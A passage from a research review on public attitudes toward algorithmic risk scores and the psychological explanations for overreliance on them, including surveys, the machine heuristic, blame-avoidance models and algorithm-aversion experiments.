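Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 Americans each compare ten pairs of decision-makers, which decided either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to grant bank loans. Some respondents compared two humans, some two algorithms, and some one of each. Each profile stated how much crime or default resulted from the decision-maker's mistakes, and what shares of white people and of minority people it wrongly detained or refused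 a loan. Respondents therefore had to weigh the two kinds of error against each other.

In the bail scenario, each additional percentage point of crime reduced a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by 1.1 points. An additional point of false positives reduced it by 0.8 points among minority defendants and 0.6 among white defendants. In the loan scenario, defaults also mattered more to respondents than wrongly refused applicants, much as in Germany. The gap between the two groups' false positive rates mattered least. Closing a 20-point gap mattered about as much to respondents as lowering both rates by 3 points. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* reports less agreement on this trade-off, with Americans divided over whether algorithms should aim for the most accurate predictions or for equal impact on different groups.

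Tolerance for errors may also depend on whether a system improves after its first mistakes. *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* reports interviews with people about software that would predict their relapses. Participants found early mistakes understandable but expected the software to improve, and one compared repeated false alarms to the boy who cried wolf.

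### Surveys that find distrust

Surveys of attitudes seem to show that people expect little of scores. In the best-known example, *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), Pew Research Center described four scoring systems to Americans and asked whether each would be fair, effective and acceptable. Forty-nine percent thought a risk score for parole would be effective, and 47 percent thought so of software that screens résumés, but only 42 and 41 percent found these uses acceptable. Fifty-four percent thought a personal finance score would be effective for businesses deciding whom to offer loans, but just 32 percent considered it fair.

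*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) reports the views of 1,566 residents of the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh, where local government uses algorithms for child welfare screening and pretrial risk assessment. It found that 37 percent approved of algorithms in criminal justice or social services, compared with 71 percent in transportation, and that 73 percent were concerned about a lack of transparency. The respondents were volunteers from a research registry. Lin and colleagues weighted the answers to match the county's population, but weighting cannot fully make up for a response rate under 20 percent.

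Only 8 percent of these residents said they had heard of an algorithm their city or county used. Even when they saw a list of the local systems, 34 percent recognised none. Most were therefore judging the idea of a public algorithm, and their answers are weak evidence of how accurate they think any particular score is.

In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a survey experiment for the research organisation RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared reactions to the same decision made by a human or an AI system. They had 5,000 Americans read two stories. In one, a well-qualified applicant does not get a job. In the other, an unemployed person loses benefits they are entitled to because they are mistakenly suspected of fraud. For each story, respondents were randomly assigned to read that either humans or an AI system had assessed the case.

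| Share who agreed | Job: AI | Job: human | Benefits: AI | Benefits: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The process was unfair | 65.3% | 23.4% | 70% | 41.5% |
| It may not find the best candidates (job), or may lead to too many incorrect decisions (benefits) | 79.8% | 59.8% | 72.4% | 56.1% |

When Treyger and colleagues later asked for a general comparison, most of those with an opinion considered humans more accurate and AI less biased.

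This seems to contradict the German finding that people expect about as many errors from algorithms as from experts. The difference may be due to the stories, both of which ended badly. Respondents who had read two stories about AI then rated human decision-makers more favourably than those who had read one or none. The German respondents answered without reading about any failure.

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) report results that resemble the German ones. They recruited 1,598 Americans through an online marketplace and described procedures for predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement to them without giving an outcome. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated the accuracy of fully automated decisions at 4.83 and that of purely human decisions at 4.90, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they rated automated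 decisions as less fair (4.64 compared with 4.89), and this difference remained when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach controlled for expected accuracy. Respondents gave the highest ratings for both fairness and accuracy to a procedure in which an official always analyses the case and also consults the algorithm.

This modest preference for humans is not universal. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite two studies that found the opposite. In one, by Araujo and colleagues (2020), people judged automated decisions to be fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe. In the other, by Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020), students preferred an algorithm to a university admissions committee.

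### How distrust and overestimation fit together

People can object to a score for reasons unrelated to its error rate. Among Pew's respondents who rejected the finance score, the most common objection was that collecting the data violates people's privacy. A quarter of those who rejected the parole score thought that it leaves no room for people to change, or that it might rest on poor information about them. More accurate predictions would not satisfy someone who believes that a prisoner should be judged on his own conduct rather than on that of others like him. Bansak and Paulson's experiment supports this, since respondents on average preferred a human to an algorithm with the same stated error rates.

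People can complain about errors and still underestimate them. Someone who would accept 6 errors per 100 from COMPAS but expects 25 will agree that it makes too many mistakes, as most of RAND's respondents did about AI. But if the true number is 37, she is also overestimating its accuracy.

Some of the apparent conflict may arise because some people distrust scores while others overestimate their accuracy. In Germany, most respondents overestimated the accuracy of COMPAS, but a quarter underestimated it. None of these surveys asked the same people to estimate an error rate and to judge fairness, so it is unknown how many people consider a score unfair and also overestimate its accuracy.

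### What people would do with a score

It is hard to infer behaviour from any of these answers. Most respondents will never use a score to decide about someone else, and the judges and caseworkers who do use scores also see the rest of the file. People's opinions can also differ from what they say they would do. In RAND's job story, respondents called the AI's assessment unfair almost three times as often as the human one. Yet 56.5 percent of those who read about the AI said they would probably take no action if it happened to them, compared with 56.7 percent of those who read about humans.

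Whether overestimating a score does harm depends on how good the person's own judgment is. Suppose again that a caseworker cannot tell which scores are wrong. She is right 70 times in 100 on her own and believes the score is right 80 times in 100, so she always follows it. If the score is actually right 73 times in 100, like SCHUFA's at the balanced threshold, her mistake is harmless because the score is still right more often than she is. If it is right only 63 times in 100, like COMPAS, she makes seven more wrong decisions per 100 than she would have made alone. If she believes she is right 90 times in 100 herself, she may ignore the score even though she overestimates it.

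## Explanations of why people take a score to be right

Most Germans overestimate how accurate COMPAS is, but that alone does not make anyone follow a score. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), reliance depends on how likely people think the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what consequences they expect from a mistake. The review concerns chatbots, but a caseworker looking at a fraud score faces the same questions.

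Some explanations of overtrust hold that people overestimate a score's accuracy. Rival explanations hold that people may know its limits and follow it anyway, to save effort or avoid blame.

### Beliefs about machines

Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, proposed that people apply a "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that spares them a closer look. In Sundar's account, when people see signs that a computer produced some information, they think of machines as objective and free from ideological bias, and they attribute these qualities to the information, usually without realizing it. The theory predicts that people will trust the same score more if it looks machine-made, and less if it comes from software with a human face.

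Sundar's evidence was an experiment with Nass in which people rated identical online news stories as better when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. But the participants' favourite source was other users, so the result may reflect their opinion of editors as much as their opinion of computers. Choosing news also differs from predicting what a person will do. A court's risk score carries another cue that Sundar describes, official authority, and a judge who believes the score may be deferring to the institution behind it.

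Later studies suggest that the heuristic varies from person to person. *Machine heuristic* (2024) developed a seven-item scale to measure it, using three surveys with 1,129 participants in total. The descriptions of machines used for the scale included "expert" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous". *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), a study of content moderation, found that people can hold a positive or a negative version of the heuristic, and that those who distrust other humans tend to be more positive about machines.

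Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a factual claim in a short post attributed to either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the heuristic rated the claims as more accurate, but the attribution made no difference across the whole sample. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, it mattered only among people who strongly endorsed the heuristic. The scale used to measure endorsement may therefore partly measure how trusting people are in general.

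The German survey is also hard to reconcile with the machine heuristic, since respondents expected about as many errors from experts as from computer programs. But it doesn't rule the heuristic out, because the heuristic is supposed to work when people aren't thinking about the question, and estimating an error rate makes them think about it.

People may also expect automation to be nearly perfect and lose faith when it visibly fails. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues report three studies with students. Participants with little experience of an automated aid considered it trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased reliance even when that reliance was unwarranted.

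Psychologists call the expectation that machines will perform almost perfectly the "perfect automation schema". *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* divides it into high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works or is broken. People who hold the schema will probably rely heavily on a new score, abandon it abruptly after it makes a mistake, and forgive the same mistake more readily in a human adviser.

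The evidence for this pattern is incomplete. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, first alone and then with a recommendation from an automated aid. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. But people may also react more strongly to failures when the adviser is human, and only a comparison with human advice could show that machines are a special case. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that recent research contradicts the schema. They designed a simulated X-ray task to make this comparison, presenting the support as coming from an AI, an expert or a novice. Few people seem to believe that automation is literally perfect, since hardly any of the German respondents thought that a program makes no errors.

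### What sellers claim

People may also expect high accuracy because a seller has promised it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has challenged several such promises as deceptive. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the software 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content, barely better than a coin toss. The software rates texts rather than people, but a teacher who believes its rating may accuse a student of cheating.

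In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of gender and racial bias. IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 different people. Both companies settled, so no court has tested these allegations. The cases also don't show how many buyers were misled, because the FTC only has to show that a claim is likely to mislead.

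If sellers' claims were the main cause, people's expectations should follow the advertised figures and vary by product. That could be true of an agency that has just bought a system, but sellers' claims are a poor explanation of what Germans think about COMPAS, because hardly any of them can have seen it advertised.

### What a number does to judgment

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, although participants had no reason to think the wheel was informative. Anchoring therefore doesn't depend on trust in machines, and a probation officer's written estimate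 should influence people about as much as an algorithm's.

Anchoring also predicts that the timing of a score affects how much people rely on it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two studies in which people followed algorithmic recommendations more closely if they saw them at the start than if they first gave a provisional judgement. Anchoring would explain this, but so would people's reluctance to abandon an answer they have already given.

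Numbers can also look more exact than they are. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes the legal scholar Surden, who calls this a "problem of false precision", in which scores lose their connection to any practical meaning. A judge may, for example, read a COMPAS decile of 8 as an 80 percent risk. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) similarly argues that a score or probability can make a person's future appear more settled than it is.

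A label such as "high risk" hides the number behind it. Lungu and Johnson, who study police use of AI, argue in Salon that once a system signals a threat, officers stop asking how certain the signal is and ask what to do about it. They add that vendors or agencies often set the threshold for an alert out of public view. An officer who doesn't know the threshold cannot tell a strong alert from a weak one.

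People may also give too little weight to facts that nobody has put into numbers. Chang and colleagues reported in 2024 that people choosing between options give an attribute more weight when they see it as a number than when they see the same information in words or pictures. A judge with a numerical risk score and a verbal account of the defendant's family might then give too much weight to the risk even if she knows exactly how accurate the score is, in which case she would be relying on the score too much without overtrusting it.

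People who neglect base rates misunderstand what a flag means. In a 1978 study, Casscells and colleagues told 60 students and doctors at Harvard's medical school about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people, then asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The correct answer is about 2 percent, because about 50 healthy people test positive for each sick person who does. The most common answer was 95 percent, and only 11 of the 60 answered correctly.

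If people read credit and fraud scores in the same way, their mistakes should be largest where the outcome is rarest. They could make this mistake even if they knew the score's error rates exactly, and it would not matter whether a computer or a person flagged the case.

### Errors that nobody sees

Experience could correct these beliefs, but only if people find out when a score was wrong. Einhorn and Hogarth pointed out in 1978 that people who select others usually learn only how those they selected turn out. An employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, so can remain confident in a poor selection method.

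The earlier credit example shows how strong this effect can be. The score flags 213 of 1,000 applicants, and the lender refuses them all. Of the 787 who receive a loan, 783 repay, so the score appears to the lender to have been right 99.5 percent of the time. Yet 196 of the 213 people refused would also have repaid, and the lender never finds this out. The score also raised the repayment rate only slightly, since 97.9 percent would have repaid if the lender had accepted everyone.

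Decisions based on a score can also produce the outcome that seems to confirm it. A borrower with a poor score may have to pay a higher interest rate and then default because of it.

Trust in a score should therefore last longest in lending, hiring and pretrial detention, where the people flagged are refused or locked up. It should be more fragile where a flag leads to an investigation, because a fraud investigator may find nothing wrong with a flagged claim. If people abandon automation after visible errors, as Dzindolet and colleagues found, false positives in lending will rarely have this effect, because lenders seldom see them. The errors lenders do see are mostly false negatives, such as a borrower with a good score who defaults. Lenders may conclude that the score is too lenient and trust its flags even more.

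### Saving effort and attention

In a 1996 chapter, Mosier and Skitka attributed automation bias to people using automated cues instead of searching carefully for information. A person looks at the output, treats the matter as settled and reads no further. This explains errors of omission particularly well, because a caseworker can skip a file that has no flag even if she would trust her own reading over the system's output.

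Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that attention is central to both automation bias and complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. A person may even look at information that contradicts the system and fail to take it in. Caseworkers with heavy workloads should therefore miss more of a score's errors than colleagues with more time, even if both groups think equally well of the score.

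Taking a score to be right is sometimes a sensible use of time. Suppose a fraud score is wrong about 10 of every 100 claims, and a caseworker notices half of the errors in the files she rereads. She has to reread 20 files, on average, to correct one error. If the score improves and is wrong about only 2 claims in 100, she has to reread 100. Ibrahim and colleagues mention "resource-rational" accounts of thinking, in which people economise in this way because their time and capacity are limited. These accounts imply that people will check a score less as it gets better, and so miss a larger share of its remaining errors.

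Whether rereading 20 files is worth the effort depends on how much harm an error does and who suffers it. A family that wrongly loses its benefits may suffer far more than the caseworker would from the extra work, but the caseworker decides how carefully to read. She could therefore make a choice that is reasonable for her but relies on the score too much from the family's point of view.

### Cover for the person who decides

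People may also follow a score to protect themselves. Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high score, and the defendant then commits a crime. Critics could point to the seemingly precise prediction that she overrode. It would have been safer for her to follow the score and cite it as her justification. A school therapist told The New Yorker that, because of potential liability, he would be unlikely to go against an AI system's assessment that a student might be suicidal.

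Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as typically unintentional, so their account fits poorly when a judge knowingly relies too much on a score. Deliberate overreliance leaves the defendant no better off than the unintentional kind.

McLaughlin and Spiess turn the idea into a mathematical model. A judge can make two mistakes: detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, at a cost of w, or releasing someone who reoffends, at a cost of r. Let p be her own estimate of the risk, after taking into account both the algorithm's recommendation and everything else she knows. If she only wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes low, she should detain when

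p > w / (w + r).

Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and the judge will suffer an additional cost, d, if she releases the defendant anyway and he reoffends. She then detains when

p > w / (w + r + d).

The recommendation lowers the judge's threshold for detention. If both mistakes are equally bad, she would normally detain anyone with a risk above 50 percent, but if d is as large as r, she detains anyone above 33 percent. A defendant whose risk she puts at 40 percent therefore goes to jail because of the recommendation, although she thinks he would probably have stayed out of trouble. Asking her how accurate the algorithm is would not reveal that her threshold had changed.

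The penalty can come from outside, such as from an audit or a malpractice suit, or from the judge's own mind. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same formula from prospect theory, which holds that people making risky decisions judge results against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. If following the recommendation is the reference point, a reoffence counts as a loss when the judge released the defendant against the recommendation. If she feels losses twice as strongly as gains, d equals r, as in the example, and she would detain the defendant even if nobody could blame her.

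McLaughlin and Spiess's model also allows for a penalty for detaining someone against a recommendation to release. They expect this penalty to be smaller in practice than the one for releasing someone against a recommendation to detain, because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If so, harsh recommendations should have more undue influence than lenient ones. Albright, however, finds that lenient recommendations influence bail judges in Kentucky, and attributes this to the judges' belief that they will be blamed less for a mistake if they followed the recommendation.

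The harm from the penalty depends on what information the algorithm has. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the algorithm each have one of two equally informative facts that together settle whether the defendant will reoffend. If wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing someone are equally bad, their formulas imply that the judge alone gets 25 cases in 100 wrong. With a well-designed recommendation and no penalty, she gets 12.5 wrong. If she feels losses from going against a recommendation to detain twice as strongly, she gets about 13 wrong. Even if she never releases anyone against such a recommendation, she gets about 19 wrong, still fewer than when she decides alone.

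The result is worse if the algorithm is much less accurate than the judge. Suppose she is right in 80 of 100 cases and the algorithm in only 60, and the penalty for departing from the recommendation is so large that she always follows it. The recommendation then adds 20 wrong decisions per 100. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations any recommendation is worse than none.

All this assumes that judges expect blame for ignoring a score. Ozer and colleagues tested whether the public would blame them. They told 2,765 Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others he followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

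Respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than a judge who decided alone, by 9 percent of the length of the scale. They also blamed a judge who rejected its advice more, by 6 percent. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. In a further sample of 1,423 people, neither following nor rejecting the algorithm had a significant effect on blame. Some respondents seem to have blamed a judge who followed the algorithm because they thought he should have used his own judgement.

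This is good evidence that following an algorithm does not generally protect judges from public blame, but it does not refute the liability explanation. Judges act on the blame they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. They may also worry less about the average citizen than about a newspaper, a superior or an election opponent. Respondents who strongly trusted experts did place more blame on a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice, so someone whose superiors think that way may face more blame for rejecting it. Ozer and colleagues tested only a release that went wrong, not an unnecessary detention.

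### Telling the explanations apart

All these explanations predict that people will sometimes follow a wrong score, so evidence that people do so does not show which explanation is correct. The explanations differ in what should make people stop following wrong scores.

| If the cause is | This should reduce overreliance | This should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Too high an opinion of machines or a seller's claim | Information about measured accuracy | Changing who bears the blame |
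| Anchoring | Judging the case before seeing the score | Saying that a person produced the number |
| Neglect of base rates | Stating how many flagged people are true cases | Stating the overall accuracy |
| Missing feedback | Following up some people whom the score would have excluded | More experience with the same decisions |
| Limited time and attention | Fewer cases per person | Changing the label from machine to human |
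| Fear of blame | Protecting people who override for good reasons | Private information about accuracy |

The word "private" in the last row matters because a judge who alone learns that a score is often wrong should still fear blame for overriding it. If everyone learns it, she can defend an override by citing the published error rate, so following the score protects her less. Both belief and liability could therefore explain a drop in reliance after a public warning, which makes it harder to interpret experiments that test accuracy information as a remedy.

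Telling people how accurate a score is could also justifiably increase reliance among those who had underestimated it. A fair test would ask participants to estimate the score's accuracy before telling them the real figure, then check whether those who had overestimated it follow the score less when it is wrong.

Changing the rules on blame also would not clearly show whether people follow a score because they believe it or because they fear going against it. A caseworker who becomes personally liable for wrongly stopping a benefit may read the file more carefully and discover that the score is less accurate than she thought, so her behaviour would change partly because her beliefs did. Removing liability might change nothing even if people do fear going against a recommendation, because the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model may be the decision-maker's own regret.

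Asking people for their own estimate of the risk as well as their decision could help distinguish overtrust from fear of blame. A judge who overtrusts a score will give an estimate too close to it. One who fears blame may estimate the risk soundly but still detain a defendant whom she would have released at the same estimated risk without the recommendation. Researchers could separately vary what people are told about the score's accuracy and how responsible they are for the decision, then see whether the estimate or the decision changes.

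McLaughlin and Spiess's model suggests withholding the score in borderline cases as another test. If a score is only information and people use it correctly, hiding it cannot improve their decisions on average. If it also creates pressure to comply, hiding it can help because people can then use what they know. An improvement would not prove that blame is the cause, since hiding the score also stops it from anchoring their judgment.

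A study's setting limits what it can show. Anonymous participants in an online experiment face no lawsuit or election, so if they follow wrong scores, liability cannot be the reason. They also have little at stake and may put in less effort than a judge would. A judge has more reason to fear blame, but also has more information of her own and, in many cases, years of practice in deciding without a score.

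## Experiments on how much weight people give to advice labelled as automated

If people follow scores because they think highly of machines, they should give the same advice more weight when they believe a computer produced it. Psychologists have tested this by giving everyone identical advice and changing only its label, or by varying what participants know about the adviser's track record. Participants usually guess things like a stranger's weight or a song's place in the charts, and rarely judge defendants or borrowers, so fear of blame plays almost no part.

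### Measuring the weight of advice

In a typical experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant has moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

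If the adviser is as accurate as the participant and their errors are independent, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5, which means moving halfway towards it. Logg, Minson and Moore note in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people usually move only 30 to 35 percent of the way towards another person's advice. A study that offers only an algorithm's advice therefore can't distinguish participants' distrust of algorithms from overconfidence in their own judgment. It needs a second group that receives the same advice from a person.

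### The same number from people or from an algorithm

In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his true weight. This was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to those people or to an algorithm that had run calculations on their estimates. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. Someone who first guessed 180 pounds would therefore go down to about 172 on the algorithm's advice and 175 on other people's.

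Further experiments gave similar results. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two weights in standard deviations (d).

| Task | Participants | Source of the human advice | Weight, human | Weight, algorithm | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| A song's chart position | 215 | Average of 275 people | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
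| How much one person would like another on a date | 286 | Average of 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| A man's weight, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Another visual estimate | 671 | One of 314 people | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The d for songs is calculated from the test statistic that Logg and colleagues report. A d of 0.42 is a modest difference. If the weights followed bell curves, a random participant from the algorithm group would give the advice more weight than a random participant from the human group about 62 times in 100.

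In the last two experiments, the human advice came from a single person, so participants had a good reason to prefer the algorithm. That reason doesn't apply to the other three, where the human advice was also an average over many people. Participants may still have assumed that an algorithm adds something to an average, and so inferred from the label that its advice was better. This design can't distinguish a preference for algorithms from a belief that they are more accurate.

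Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgment and decision making, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave it 0.11 less.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 people recruited online with 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Both groups estimated the man's weight and three probabilities, including the chance that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm's advice, while the professionals heavily discounted advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the online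 participants'. But the accuracy comparison covers only three events, and the advice on one was badly wrong, putting the chance of sanctions at 12 percent before they were imposed.

Judges and caseworkers are more like these professionals than like online participants. If experienced people discount all advice, overrides could be frequent in field studies even where laypeople would follow the score, and they would not prove that the people overriding the score distrust algorithms in particular.

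### After people have seen the algorithm err

Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments knew nothing about the algorithm's past performance. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) varied this knowledge in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted real business students' success as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw the model's errors, their own errors or both for 15 students, while a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's estimates or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

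The model forecast more accurately than the human in every study, but people who had seen its forecasts chose it less often than people who had not. This was true even of the group that had seen both the model's and the human's forecasts, although 83 percent of them had seen the model do better. Seeing the human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

The size of the effect varied. The reported test statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between having seen both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model in the first study, and 0.23 in a study where participants chose between the model and another person. In two studies where participants instead ranked American states by number of airline passengers, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.15. People's errors in those two studies were almost twice as large as the model's, compared with 15 to 29 percent larger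 in the studies that used forecasts about students. A clear advantage for the model seems to weaken the aversion without removing it. Among participants who had seen the model outperform the human forecasts, the effect in the smaller airline study could be due to chance.

After 15 rounds of feedback, participants had good reason to lose confidence in the student model, which the researchers had introduced as sophisticated and the work of thoughtful analysts. Its forecasts were off by about 22 or 23 percentile points on average. If the students were spread evenly over the percentiles, someone who answered "50" every time would be off by 25. But participants were wrong to bet on their own estimates instead, which were off by about 27 points.

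Part of the asymmetry also arises because people are lenient towards themselves. In the first study, participants who had seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it 0.55 points lower on a five-point scale than those who had not, while those who had seen their own forecasts rated their confidence in their own estimates only 0.23 points lower. When the human forecaster was someone else, the drops were 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the person. Participants therefore lost more confidence in the model than in another person, as the "perfect automation schema" predicts, but the difference was much smaller than when they compared the model with themselves.

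Beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain participants' choices in these studies. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human, particularly after seeing the model perform. Having to choose only one may have contributed. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. That arrangement is closer to the position of a judge with a risk score.

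Logg and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. They reused the airline task without showing participants a track record, and 66 percent chose the algorithm over their own estimate, while 88 percent chose it over another participant's. In Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, too, people either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 study as proof of a general aversion to algorithms, although it concerns how people respond after seeing one fail.

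### Identical loan assessments

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) used a task closer to real scoring in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*. They showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, each with an estimated chance of repayment attributed to either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". After each one, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid. In every version, four of the ten applicants repaid although the assessor had expected them to default. These errors were split evenly between men and women for half the participants, while for the other half all four were women and the assessor was right about every man.

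The model and the analyst had made identical assessments, but by the end participants rated the model as less accurate (d = 0.27), less fair (d = 0.33) and harder to understand (d = 0.41) than the analyst. They were also less willing to have their own bank use it (d = 0.53). The sample was small, so the smaller differences need replication.

Participants rated the model and the analyst about the same before the first error. The ratings diverged afterwards, mainly when the errors affected women. In that version, the first error lowered the model's perceived accuracy by 0.71 standard deviations more than the analyst's. When the errors affected both sexes, perceived accuracy fell by a similar amount for the model and the analyst. By the end, participants rated an analyst who was biased against women about as highly as an unbiased model, and two participants praised the biased analyst as fair.

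This fits the earlier suggestion that RAND's respondents judged AI so harshly because both stories ended badly. But lenders seldom see errors like these, because they refuse the borrowers involved. So the result probably applies better to the public, who hear about errors from the news, than to the loan officers who use the score.

### Tasks that seem to need a human

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. They ran four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000. In a short article about the research, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), they suggest that consumers expect algorithms to be less effective at tasks where humans rely on intuition or emotion.

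Whether a task seems objective depends partly on how it is presented. Boston University's summary of the research describes two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. More people clicked on the one claiming that objective, quantifiable data are the best way to choose whom to date than on the one that only mentioned the algorithm. Clicks show only interest, though, and many people who clicked might have ignored the advice.

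Castelo and colleagues report that people use algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seem to understand emotions in a more human way. This finding fits poorly with the machine heuristic, which implies that people should trust software less when it has human features.

Public employees seem to make a similar distinction. In a 2021 study by Nagtegaal, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise, they considered human decisions fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic decisions fairer for simple ones.

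Logg and colleagues' dating experiment does not fit this pattern, since participants gave the algorithm more weight even when predicting attraction. One possible reason is that they had to rate attraction from 1 to 100, which makes it look measurable. Scoring systems also turn questions like whether a child is safe at home into numbers. If Castelo and colleagues are right, a caseworker may trust an algorithm more with "How high is this family's risk from 1 to 20?" than with "Is this child in danger?", even if it is equally accurate at both.

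### Invented predictions about oneself

The advice in all these experiments contained real information, but other studies give people descriptions of themselves that contain none. In a demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer had 39 students take a personality test and later gave them all the same text, made to look like an individual result. He had compiled it largely from an astrology book. The students rated its accuracy at 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. Psychologists have since used the terms Forer effect and Barnum effect for people's tendency to accept vague statements that are true of almost everyone as accurate descriptions of themselves.

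In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people invented predictions about their own investment behaviour, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology, and asked how valid, reliable, useful and personal the predictions seemed. Participants who believed the AI's predictions also tended to believe the other two. Those who believed in the paranormal or viewed AI favourably rated the AI's predictions higher. The researchers found no evidence that people who think more analytically were harder to convince.

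People who believed one of the three sources tended to believe the others, so much of this belief probably reflects a general readiness to accept predictions about oneself, whoever makes them. The link with attitudes to AI suggests that opinions about the technology also play a part. Neither study involved anyone judging another person, and both used texts that people had little reason to reject. The consumers who complained to vzbv about their new SCHUFA labels were much less accepting. The practical lesson is only that a company selling personality profiles of job applicants can't prove the profiles are accurate by showing that applicants recognise themselves in them.

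### Which conditions favour appreciation or aversion

In the meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to the individual. In other contexts people preferred humans, by half a standard deviation on average. The first condition is unsurprising, since it nearly amounts to saying that people prefer the adviser they consider better. The second is more informative. A score treats a person as a member of a statistical group, so people who think a parole or child protection case calls for individual treatment should dislike the score however accurate they believe it to be.

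Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis that agrees. That analysis separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" in people's decisions. In a 2024 preprint, Logg and Schlund also explain the conflicting results by the difference between hypothetical and real judgements. But in Logg's own experiments, appreciation appeared when people made real estimates, often with a bonus for accuracy. So researchers agree that it matters whether participants have to act on the advice, but the evidence conflicts on whether this makes them rely on automated advice more or less.

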